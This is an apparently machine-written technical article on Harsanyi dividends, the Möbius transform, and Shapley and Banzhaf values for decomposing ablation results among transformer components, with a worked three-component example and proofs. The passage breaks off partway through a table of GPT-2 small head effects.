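# Harsanyi dividends and the Möbius transform: splitting the joint effects of network components into pure interactions

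## What is being decomposed when parts of a network are switched off?

A Harsanyi dividend is the part of a joint result that belongs to one group of participants, beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve by acting together. The economist John Harsanyi used dividends in 1963 to generalise the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 for dividing a shared gain among individuals. The Möbius transform is the formula that turns a full list of group results into dividends, and the original list can always be rebuilt from them.

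Both tools are also used to study trained neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how the inside of a network produces its behaviour, often switch off parts of a model and measure how the output changes. Doing this for many combinations of parts gives them one number per combination, and they can use dividends to decompose these numbers.

### Components and ablation

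Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain that every head and block takes its input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because all the outputs go into one sum, an early head can affect any later part of the network.

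A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can switch off. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) includes attention heads, MLP blocks, features (patterns of activity that an auxiliary network extracts from the model) and single directions in the residual stream. Several heads can also form one component if the experimenter always switches them off together. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network, and this choice greatly affects the number of components. In the five open models that Li and Subramani compared, heads and MLP blocks together numbered between 234 (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B). Dividing the MLP blocks into individual neurons instead gave between 229,376 and 350,208 units. Erramilli treats the choice of units as a hypothesis because the model's computation may not divide along the same lines.

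Ablation means replacing a component's output with a reference value. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies each component's output by a gate before adding it to the residual stream. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it, while the model's learned weights don't change. Removing a component's output eliminates its direct contribution to the answer and also changes what later layers compute, because they no longer receive that output.

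Zero is only one possible replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also describe mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation, which substitutes its output on a different prompt. They consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. The choice affects the results, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out, and papers often don't state it explicitly.

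### The output metric

Measuring how much an ablation changed the output requires summarizing it as a single number. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every word or word fragment that could come next. A common metric is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers.

The sensible continuation of "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" is "Bob". Erramilli measures the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". This margin is positive when the model ranks "Bob" above "Alice" and negative when it ranks "Alice" higher. An ablation can change the margin considerably without changing the word the model produces, as long as the margin doesn't cross zero. Experimenters usually average the margin over many sentences of the same form with different names.

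Heimersheim and Nanda give several reasons for preferring the logit difference. A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change the difference, which is useful for studying how the model picks between the names. The logit difference also registers partial effects, whereas accuracy may not change until the model crosses some threshold, and the whole change is then attributed to whichever component pushed it over. Probabilities are harder to compare because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. One weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell.

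### Presence games and damage games

Let N be the set of n components that the experiment may switch off, with the ablation method and metric held fixed. Everything outside N stays intact. The results can be written down in two natural ways.

The **presence game** v assigns to each subset S of N the network's measured output when the components in S are intact and the other components in N are ablated. So v(N) is the output of the intact network, and v(∅) is the output with all n components ablated.

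The **damage game** records losses. For a subset A, w(A) is how much the metric falls when A is ablated and the rest of N stays intact:

w(A) = v(N) − v(N∖A)

where N∖A means all the components except those in A. One run of the model with A ablated is enough for both, since the score of that run is v(N∖A) and subtracting it from v(N) gives w(A). Erramilli works with the damage version, taking the clean margin minus the ablated margin, and *ObserverBench* (2026) applies the same subtraction prompt by prompt to sets of heads that it removes together.

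The term "game" comes from economics. *TopoSHAP* (2026) defines a cooperative game as a set of players together with a function that assigns a number to every subset of them. Each subset is called a coalition, and its number is the value it secures on its own. The full set, N, is the grand coalition. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to networks by treating the trained network as the game, its units as the players, and the network's performance with only a coalition's units as that coalition's value. "Player" and "component" therefore mean the same thing here, as do "game" and "set function", the mathematical term for a rule that assigns one number to every subset.

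Game theorists usually require v(∅) = 0, because a coalition with no players earns nothing. But a network with all its players ablated may still score above zero. In *ProxySPEX*, for example, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated the attention heads in a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as players. They set the output of every head outside S to zero and defined v(S) as the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. Even when S is empty, the other layers still run and the model can still answer some questions correctly. Subtracting v(∅) from every value restores the convention. The damage game already satisfies it, because ablating nothing does no damage.

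Damage can be negative, meaning that the network performs better with a part removed. When Dixit and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B (an expert is a sub-network that the model uses for only some words), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose slightly.

Each of the n components is either intact or ablated, so there are 2^n possible measurements, one for each subset of components. Three components give 8 and twenty give just over a million. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and so about 2 × 10^43 subsets. For the 234 components of Gemma 2 2B, the number of subsets has 71 digits. Dixit and colleagues needed just under nine days on one graphics processor for their 256 experts, even though they sampled only 1,000 of the possible orders of removal, which cover at most about a quarter of a million subsets.

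### Why single ablations do not add up

With so many subsets, it is easier to ablate the components one at a time and add up the losses. The sum is accurate if each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. Often a component's contribution depends on the others, and the sum can then overestimate or underestimate the joint effect.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing just one throw makes no difference. The two separate effects add up to zero, even though removing both throws would have saved the bottle.

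Adding up the losses gives the opposite error for a torch. The torch needs both a battery and a bulb, so removing either one removes all of the light. The two losses therefore add up to twice the light the torch produced.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as logic gates. Suppose component C depends on components A and B, and only C connects directly to the output. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so a search that corrupts one component at a time finds all three. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), corrupting A or B alone doesn't break the behaviour, so the search finds only C.

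Both patterns occur in real networks. The best-documented example of backup comes from GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. Earlier work traced the model's answer to a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, which includes three "name mover" heads that raise the score of the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. This change, about a tenth of the margin, understates the three heads' contribution because eight other heads compensate for their loss. Ablating the three together with these eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

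Unlike the two rocks, the backup heads do much of their work only after the main heads are switched off, as if Billy threw only when Suzy missed. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, no one had found fully interchangeable components in large language models, all active at once and each sufficient alone; redundant components more often each add something. Backup is also usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it replaced about 70% of the lost effect. So ablating a single component will more often understate its effect than miss it entirely.

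The same circuit also contains a counterpart to the torch. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and pass on its position, and a later group of heads uses that information to steer the model away from the repeated name. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested all 36 pairs made up of one head from each group. In every pair, ablating one head shrank the effect of ablating the other, so the loss from removing both was smaller than the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

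They also found an odder result using resample ablation on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The effect of the other 118 heads evidently depends on whether the circuit is intact. If it is, removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit has been ablated, removing them *raises* the logit difference by 1.08, so their remaining influence favours the wrong name. A single number for their contribution can't describe both effects.

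### A three-component example

The same difficulties appear in a made-up network with three components, where the numbers are small enough to check by hand. Component 1 or component 2 alone produces a score of 2, and having both adds nothing. Component 3 produces nothing by itself, but it raises the score by 1 when component 1 or 2 is present. Components 1 and 2 back each other up perfectly, which makes the arithmetic simpler than in a real model.

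Each row below is one run of the network.

| Intact components S | Score v(S) | Ablated components A | Damage w(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | none | 0 |

The intact network scores 3. Ablating component 1 alone doesn't change the score, because component 2 still does the job and component 3 still strengthens it. Ablating component 2 alone doesn't change it either. Ablating both reduces the score to 0, because component 3 remains but has nothing to strengthen.

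The single ablations add up to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which leaves 2 of the 3 points unattributed. If we instead start from the empty network and add each component by itself, the scores are 2, 2 and 0. These add up to 4, one more than the full network scores. This total counts the shared job twice and gives component 3 no credit.

Component 1 has no single effect. Adding it to an empty network raises the score by 2, and adding it when only component 3 is present raises the score by 3. If component 2 is present, adding component 1 changes nothing, with or without component 3. Component 3's effect also varies, since it adds 0 to an empty network and 1 to any other. Some of the score seems to belong to combinations, such as the extra point that appears only when component 3 is present with component 1 or 2, while the overlap between components 1 and 2 seems to need subtracting.

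All eight numbers are known, so further experiments on this network would not settle how much of v(N) belongs to each component and how much to each group. That requires a rule for calculating these amounts from the eight numbers.

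## What is a Harsanyi dividend, and why does every set function have exactly one set of them?

Harsanyi's rule works upwards from the smallest groups. Each single component gets credit for the score it produces alone. Each pair gets credit for whatever it scores beyond the credits of its two members, each trio for whatever remains after its members and its pairs have had theirs, and so on up to the full set. The credit that belongs to a group S in this way is its Harsanyi dividend, m(S). Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*, describe it as the earnings from a coalition's cooperation that its smaller subcoalitions had not yet realised. In symbols:

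m(S) = v(S) − Σ_{T⊊S} m(T)

where T ⊊ S means that T is a subset of S other than S itself. The number of components in S is the order of the dividend.

The empty set is one of these subsets. It has no proper subsets, so its dividend m(∅) equals v(∅), the score of the fully ablated network. Subtracting v(∅) from every score makes m(∅) zero and doesn't change the other dividends.

### The dividends of the three-component network

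The recursion turns the eight scores of the made-up network into eight dividends.

| Group S | Score v(S) | Sum of the smaller groups' dividends | Dividend m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | −2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 + 2 + 0 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | −1 |

Components 1 and 2 each have a dividend of 2 because either can do the same job alone. Together they still score only 2, so the pair's dividend is −2, which corrects for counting the job twice. Component 3 scores nothing by itself, so its dividend is 0. It adds 1 to the score of either partner, so the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have a dividend of 1. When all three are present, this boost happens only once, so the trio's dividend is −1, which corrects for counting the boost in both pairs.

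The dividends add up to 3, the score of the intact network, with the positive ones totalling 6 and the negative ones −3. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) shows that every game can be split in this way into the difference between two games with only non-negative dividends.

A group's dividend is negative when the dividends of the smaller groups within it add up to more than the group's score. The two negative dividends here subtract that excess. They don't mean that any component is harmful, because adding a component to this network never lowers the score, whatever else is present.

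A component whose own dividend is zero isn't necessarily idle either. Component 3 has m(3) = 0 but belongs to three groups with non-zero dividends. According to Dehez, a player contributes nothing to any coalition exactly when *every* group containing that player has a dividend of zero. Each of n components belongs to 2^(n−1) groups, so checking this takes far more than one ablation.

Dehez also gives a result for one-way dependence. If component j adds nothing unless component i is present, then every group that contains j but not i has a dividend of zero. A downstream head that can only use the output of one particular upstream head would produce this pattern. Component 3 doesn't, because it can work with either component 1 or component 2.

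### A formula without recursion

Substituting the smaller dividends into the recursion expresses each dividend directly in terms of scores. For a pair,

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

and for a trio,

m({i, j, k}) = v({i, j, k}) − v({i, j}) − v({i, k}) − v({j, k}) + v({i}) + v({j}) + v({k}) − v(∅)

The sign changes each time the subset loses a member. The general formula, which is the Möbius transform, is

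m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

where |S| is the number of components in S. For the example's trio it gives 3 − 2 − 3 − 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 − 0 = −1, as before.

The alternating signs are the same as in inclusion–exclusion, a method for counting overlapping groups. To count the people in a room who speak French or German, you add the French speakers to the German speakers, then subtract those who speak both because they were counted twice. With a third language, people who speak all three are added three times and subtracted three times, once for each pair of languages, so you add them back once.

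### Proof that the dividends rebuild the scores

Moving the sum in the recursion to the other side gives the inverse transform:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T)

The score of any group is the sum of the dividends of all its subgroups, including the group itself. The pattern for pairs and trios suggests that the alternating formula satisfies this equation for groups of every size, but we still have to prove it.

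Take the numbers m(R) that the alternating formula produces and add them up over all subsets R of S:

Σ_{R⊆S} m(R) = Σ_{R⊆S} Σ_{T⊆R} (−1)^{|R|−|T|} v(T)

A given score v(T) appears in this double sum once for every set R that contains T and lies inside S. Collecting all the appearances of each score gives

Σ_{T⊆S} v(T) × [ Σ_{T⊆R⊆S} (−1)^{|R|−|T|} ]

If T = S, the only possible R is S itself, and the bracket equals 1. If T is smaller than S, some component i is in S but not in T. We can pair each set R between T and S that lacks i with the same set plus i, so that every R belongs to exactly one pair. The sets in a pair differ in size by one, so their terms have opposite signs and cancel, and the bracket is 0. The sum therefore reduces to v(S), which completes the proof.

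The binomial theorem gives the same result. If S has d more members than T, there are "d choose k" sets R with k of these extra members, and the bracket is the expansion of (1 − 1)^d, which is 0 for every d above 0 and 1 when d = 0.

The dividends are the only numbers that add up to v in this way. Suppose a list m′ also satisfies v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m′(T) for every S. For the empty set, the sum has one term, so m′(∅) = v(∅). For a single component, the sum has two terms, m′(∅) and the component's own value, so the equation fixes the second. For each larger group S, every term except m′(S) belongs to a smaller group whose value is already fixed, so the equation fixes m′(S) too. Since the dividends satisfy the same equations, m′ must be the list of dividends.

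The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so even a table of 2^n random numbers has exactly one set of dividends. The existence of the decomposition is therefore no evidence that a network contains interacting parts. Any such evidence has to come from the sizes and pattern of the dividends. The transform also doesn't shorten the list, since n components give 2^n scores and 2^n dividends. The dividends give a shorter description only if most of them are close to zero.

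### Unanimity games

The equation v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T) also expresses the set function as a mixture of very simple ones. For a group T, the unanimity game u_T has the value 1 for every coalition that includes all of T and 0 for every other coalition. The torch is the unanimity game of the battery and the bulb. Multiplying each unanimity game by the dividend of its group and adding the results gives back the original set function:

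v = Σ_{T⊆N} m(T) u_T

In the example, v = 2u₁ + 2u₂ − 2u₁₂ + u₁₃ + u₂₃ − u₁₂₃. The score of {1, 3} is the sum of the coefficients on the terms whose groups lie inside {1, 3}. These terms are 2u₁ and u₁₃, so the score is 2 + 1 = 3.

A set function on n components is a list of 2^n numbers, one per subset, so it is a vector in a 2^n-dimensional space. Given a basis of that space, every vector can be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way, and the weights are its coordinates. The standard basis has one function per subset, equal to 1 for that subset and 0 for all others, and its coordinates are the raw scores. The unanimity games form another basis, whose coordinates are the dividends. Béal and colleagues count 2^n − 1 dimensions because they fix v(∅) at zero.

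Changing from one basis to another is a linear operation, so when experimenters average the metric over many prompts, the dividends of the averaged metric equal the averages of the dividends on the separate prompts. But a pair with a dividend of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half will have an average dividend of zero.

### A polynomial with one term per group

For each component i, let x_i be 1 if the component is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The product of the x_i over a group is 1 only when every member is intact, so it behaves exactly like that group's unanimity game. The set function then becomes a polynomial:

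f(x) = Σ_{S⊆N} m(S) ∏_{i∈S} x_i

It is multilinear, meaning that no variable appears with a power above one. Squaring a variable would change nothing here because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

Sometimes this form gives the dividends without any recursion. In the example, "component 1 or component 2 is present" corresponds to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The network scores 2 when this holds and one more point if component 3 is also there, so

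f(x) = (2 + x₃)(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

The coefficients are the dividends in the table.

The polynomial is also defined when the x_i lie between 0 and 1. If each component is independently intact with probability x_i, f(x) is the expected score. Setting all three to one half gives 1.875, the average of the eight scores. However, f doesn't generally predict the score when an experimenter turns a component's output down to half strength, because the polynomial is only guaranteed to match the network's score when every gate is fully open or fully closed.

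### The derivative at the empty network

A third way to describe dividends uses discrete derivatives. The discrete derivative Δ_i v(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in score from adding component i when the components in S are already present. The dividend of a pair is the change in one component's derivative when the other component is added to the empty network. In the example, adding component 1 raises the score by 2 when the network is empty and by 0 when component 2 is present, so the pair's dividend is 0 − 2 = −2.

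For any group T and any set S of other components already present, the same operation gives

Δ_T v(S) = Σ_{W⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|W|} v(S ∪ W)

When S = ∅, Δ_T v(S) is the Möbius transform m(T). The dividend of a group T is therefore its joint effect when all the other components are absent.

If component 3 is present from the start, the joint effect of components 1 and 2 changes from their dividend of −2 to v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3}) + v({3}) = 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. The extra −1 is the dividend of the trio. In general, the derivative Δ_T v(S) is the sum of the dividends m(T ∪ R) over all subsets R of S, so the dividends of larger groups determine how a joint effect changes as other components are added. Interaction indices average these derivatives over many backgrounds S.

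We can get the same answer by differentiating the polynomial f with respect to x₁ and then x₂. The result is −2 − x₃, which is −2 when component 3 is absent and −3 when it is present.

Using an empty background is a strong choice for a real network. With all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small as players, measuring the dividend of two heads takes four runs, each with at most two heads intact.

### Shapley, Harsanyi and Rota

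Dividends come from economics and Möbius functions from combinatorics. Shapley started from a gap in game theory, which assumed that players could evaluate every prospect they might face but had no general way to evaluate the prospect of having to play another game. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), he derived a value from three axioms. Dehez and Béal et al. both credit him with showing that unanimity games form a basis, which reduces valuing an arbitrary game to valuing very simple ones.

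Shapley's theory also took assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. One was that a game's characteristic function, which lists the value of each coalition, represents the game adequately. Making the same assumption in an ablation study means treating the scores as a complete description of the network.

In 1959 Harsanyi gave the coefficients in Shapley's expansion their first economic meaning. He proposed that each coalition pays a dividend, which its members divide among themselves. A negative dividend is in effect a charge. In 1963 he extended the idea to bargaining in which players can't freely transfer gains to each other, so a coalition has a range of possible outcomes instead of a single total to divide.

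*The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) states the 1963 solution formally. Once the players' utilities are rescaled to be comparable, each group T gives every member the same amount ξ_T. Player i's payoff within coalition S is the sum of ξ_T over all groups T inside S that contain i. Each coalition's payoffs must also be efficient, meaning that no alternative makes all its members better off. When players can transfer gains freely, the amounts given to the members of T add up to its dividend, so |T| × ξ_T = m(T).

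The mathematics is older. August Ferdinand Möbius published his inversion formula in 1832 for whole numbers, with sums over the divisors of a number. Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, extended the approach to partially ordered sets, in which not every pair of elements has to be ordered. The subsets of N, ordered by inclusion, are an example. {1} comes before {1, 2}, but {1} and {2} have no order between them. Rota credited the first coherent statement of the general formula to Louis Weisner, an independent rediscovery to Philip Hall and the fully general version to Morgan Ward. He found it strange that none of them had pursued what it meant for counting problems.

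Rota's guiding comparison was with the calculus of differences. If you know the running total of deposits in a bank account, you can subtract yesterday's total from today's to get today's deposit. The Möbius function similarly recovers individual values from totals taken over a partial order. For a finite collection, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Möbius inversion* describes the function as the inverse of the matrix that records, for each pair of elements, whether the first comes before or equals the second. For numbers in a line, the only nonzero entries in the inverse are 1 and −1, which correspond to adding today's total and subtracting yesterday's.

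The signs for subsets follow from this. A single component has two ordered states, absent then present, and its Möbius function is 1 from a state to itself and −1 from absent to present. A subset of N combines n such choices, and Rota showed that the Möbius function of a combination is the product of the individual Möbius functions. Each component in S but not in T contributes a factor of −1, so the sign is (−1)^{|S|−|T|}. Rota called inclusion–exclusion the simplest but also the typical case of the general principle.

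Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, extend the method in two ways. First, the values can be vectors instead of single numbers, because the inversion needs only addition and subtraction. An experimenter could therefore keep the logits of all possible next words and calculate a vector of dividends for each group. Second, the groups don't have to include every subset and can be the nodes of a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows that never loops back. The synergy at a node is its value minus the synergies of all the nodes upstream of it. Each node stands for a coalition, not for a layer or head of a neural network. The usual axioms don't determine a unique Shapley value in this wider setting, so Forré and Jansma introduce two new ones that do.

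### What makes an interaction "pure"

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) define "pure interaction" precisely in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. They study the inputs of a model, such as the pixels of an image, and treat an input as absent when it has a fixed baseline value. A function is a pure interaction of a group S of inputs if it depends on every input in S and no others, and is zero whenever any input in S is at its baseline.

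Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂², with both baselines at zero. The constant a belongs to the empty set, bx₁² to the first input, c sin x₂ to the second, and dx₁x₂² to the pair. The Möbius transform separates these parts by holding some inputs at their baselines, letting the others vary, and subtracting the parts that belong to smaller sets of inputs. They call the resulting functions synergies and prove that every function is a sum of pure interactions in exactly one way.

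When each component is either present or ablated, the only pure interactions among the members of S are non-zero multiples of the unanimity game u_S. A pure interaction ignores everything outside S and vanishes when any member of S is missing, so it can be non-zero only for coalitions containing all of S, and it must have the same value for all of them. The term m(S)u_S is therefore a pure interaction whenever the dividend m(S) isn't zero.

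Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then ask which methods could assign an interaction score to every group. They impose four conditions, which translate to components as follows:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all non-empty groups add up to the difference between the intact network's output and the fully ablated network's.
- **Null feature:** if a component never affects the output, every group containing it scores zero.
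- **Linearity of zero-valued functions:** if a group scores zero on one function, adding that function to another doesn't change the group's score on the other.
- **Baseline test:** if switching the members of S on and off has no effect while everything outside S is ablated, S scores zero.

Only one method satisfies all four, and for components it gives the dividends. To prove this, we define a set function v_S for each group S by v_S(A) = v(A ∩ S), where A ∩ S is the part of A that lies in S. Components outside S have no effect on v_S, so the difference v − v_S is zero whenever they are all ablated. By the baseline test, S scores zero on this difference, so by linearity it has the same score on v as on v_S.

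On v_S, the components outside S have no effect, so by the null condition only subgroups of S can have non-zero scores. By completeness, these scores add up to v(S) − v(∅). If S is a single component i, the only score is v({i}) − v(∅). If S is larger, the previous steps have already fixed the scores of its smaller subgroups, and subtracting them from v(S) − v(∅) gives the score of S, as in Harsanyi's recursion.

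Completeness and the null condition are common requirements in this literature, and the linearity condition is weaker than the usual one. The baseline test distinguishes these scores from others because it measures interactions with the rest of the network ablated. If we replaced it with the opposite test, under which S scores zero if switching its members has no effect while everything else is intact, the same proof would give a different set of scores that is also unique. In the example, components 1 and 2 as a pair would then score 3, not −2. The scores are therefore unique only once the experimenter has chosen a background.

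The test also assumes that the baseline represents absence. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that some models may have no such baseline, and that methods of this kind may then be unsuitable. Ablation has the same problem, since it uses a reference value to represent a missing component.

A dividend is "pure" in the sense that it excludes everything the formula has already credited to smaller groups. The word also suggests that the group's members work together through a distinct mechanism, which the algebra doesn't establish. Suppose two components each add 1 to a margin and never influence each other. If the metric is the margin, the scores for neither component, each one alone, and both together are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the pair's dividend is 0. If the metric records only whether the margin has reached 2, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the pair's dividend is 1. The components do the same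 thing in both cases, so the interaction comes from the threshold in the metric.

The size of a dividend also doesn't show how its members produced it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, a pure interaction of two inputs. Its value is 2¹⁰¹ when both inputs are 2 and their baselines are 0. The first input is raised to the hundredth power and the second only to the first, but measurements that switch each input fully on or off can't distinguish their roles.

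The sign of a dividend also doesn't reliably distinguish cooperation from redundancy. The dividend is positive for cooperation in the torch example and negative for redundancy with the two rock throwers, but this pattern fails if a third person throws a rock that could also shatter the bottle alone. Each thrower then has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the trio has +1, although the throwers are as redundant as before. The trio's dividend is positive only because the dividends of the individuals and pairs sum to 0, while the value for all three throwers together is 1.

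## How do Shapley and Banzhaf values share the dividends among single components?

There is one dividend for every group, but experimenters often want a single number for each component, for instance to rank the attention heads in a model. A component's own dividend excludes its joint effects with other components, so a scoring rule also specifies how much of each group's dividend goes to each member. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and two scores from ordinary ablation experiments all divide the dividends differently.

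### Shapley values give equal shares

Restoring the components of a fully ablated network one at a time changes the score at each step. A component's Shapley value, φ_i, is the average change from restoring that component, taken over all possible orders.

The change when component i arrives is a discrete derivative, so it equals the sum of the dividends of the groups that i completes, meaning the groups containing i whose other members are all already intact. Each group's whole dividend therefore goes to the member that arrives last.

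In a random order, every member of a group S is equally likely to be the last, so each collects m(S) with probability 1/|S|. Averaging over orders gives

φ_i = Σ_{S∋i} m(S)/|S|

where the sum runs over all groups S that contain i. Dehez credits Harsanyi with showing that equal division of the dividends produces the Shapley value. The formula now also appears in machine learning. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, applies it to the stored memories of an AI agent, and Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, apply it to a model's input features.

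In the three-component network, the Shapley value of component 1 is the sum of its own dividend of 2, half of the −2 it shares with component 2, half of the 1 it shares with component 3, and a third of the −1 shared by all three. This gives 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.33 = 1.17. Component 2 has the same value, and component 3 has 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.67. Before rounding, the three values add up to 3, the score of the intact network.

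With only three players, an experimenter can calculate Shapley values exactly from eight runs. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) does this for the three inputs of an attention head. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies from there. Inputs outside the coalition take their activations from a corrupted prompt. The method then combines an earlier component's effects through the three inputs, using these Shapley values as weights.

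### Banzhaf values give shares that shrink faster

The Banzhaf value replaces the random order with coin flips. Each component other than i is intact with probability one half, independently of the rest, and β_i is the average change from restoring i. Component i still collects the dividends of the groups it completes. It completes a group S only if the other |S| − 1 members are all intact, which has probability 1/2^(|S|−1), so

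β_i = Σ_{S∋i} m(S)/2^(|S|−1)

*A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) derives the shares by counting sets. Of the 2^(n−1) sets that lack i, 2^(n−|S|) contain every other member of S.

The Banzhaf value gives the same shares as the Shapley value for groups of one or two components. It gives each member of a trio a quarter of the dividend instead of a third, which changes the scores in the example to 1.25, 1.25 and 0.75.

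The Banzhaf values add up to 3.25, but the network scores only 3. A random order has exactly one last member in each group, so the Shapley shares of a dividend always add up to the whole. With coin flips, each member of a trio gets a quarter of its dividend, so the Banzhaf values count only three quarters of it. Here that dividend is −1, and leaving out a quarter of it makes the total 0.25 too high. The share left out grows with the size of the group. Ten components with a joint dividend of 1 have Shapley values of 0.1 each, but Banzhaf values of about 0.002 each, which add up to only 0.02.

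We can also use Banzhaf values to approximate the set function by a constant plus a fixed amount for each intact component, and their total doesn't matter for this use. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, recall an earlier result that the Banzhaf values are the amounts that minimise the squared error over all 2^n subsets. The best fit to the example is 0.25 + 1.25x₁ + 1.25x₂ + 0.75x₃. It predicts 0.25 for the empty network and 3.5 for the intact one, where the true scores are 0 and 3. The fit weights all subsets equally, so it doesn't have to match these two exactly. Shapley values also solve a least-squares problem, but with different weights on the subsets and a requirement that they add up to the correct total.

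The two values also differ in how many other components are intact when component i is added. For the Shapley value, components are added in a random order, so any number of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to be intact. For the Banzhaf value, a coin flip determines whether each of the others is intact, so usually about half are. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small as players, about 95% of the Banzhaf backgrounds have between 60 and 83 intact heads. Lightly damaged networks, with at least 130 of the other heads intact, make up only about a tenth of the Shapley backgrounds. Both values therefore mostly describe what a head does in a heavily damaged model.

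To determine Shapley values, an experiment must also vary the number of intact components. Behnam proved that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, its records can't determine the value of any memory. The same argument applies to ablation. Suppose an experimenter tests the example only with two components intact, and finds scores of 2, 3 and 3. Adding 1 to every component's own dividend and subtracting 2 from the score of the empty network would leave these scores unchanged, but would raise every Shapley value by 1.

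### Restoring or ablating a single component

Experimenters often use scores that need far fewer runs. One is the effect of restoring a single component in an otherwise ablated network:

v({i}) − v(∅) = m({i})

This score gives a component all of its own dividend and no share of any larger group's. In the example, these scores added up to 4, one more than the intact network's score, because they leave out the larger groups' dividends, which total −1.

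The other score is the damage from ablating a single component in the intact network:

v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = Σ_{S∋i} m(S)

Removing i breaks up every group it belongs to, so i's score includes the *full* dividend of each of these groups. The other members' scores include it too, so the total counts a pair's dividend twice and a trio's three times. In the example, the single dividends add up to 4, the pairs' to 0, and the trio's is −1, which is why the single ablations added up to only 4 + 2 × 0 + 3 × (−1) = 1.

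Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show how much a head's effect can depend on the background. They took ten heads of GPT-2 small as players, used mean ablation on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets. For each head, they report how much restoring it changes the logit difference when the other nine are ablated, and the smallest and largest changes over all backgrounds. Heads are numbered from 0, so head 10.0 is the first head in layer 10.

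| Head | Restored alone | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| 8.6 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 9.6 | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 9.9 | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |

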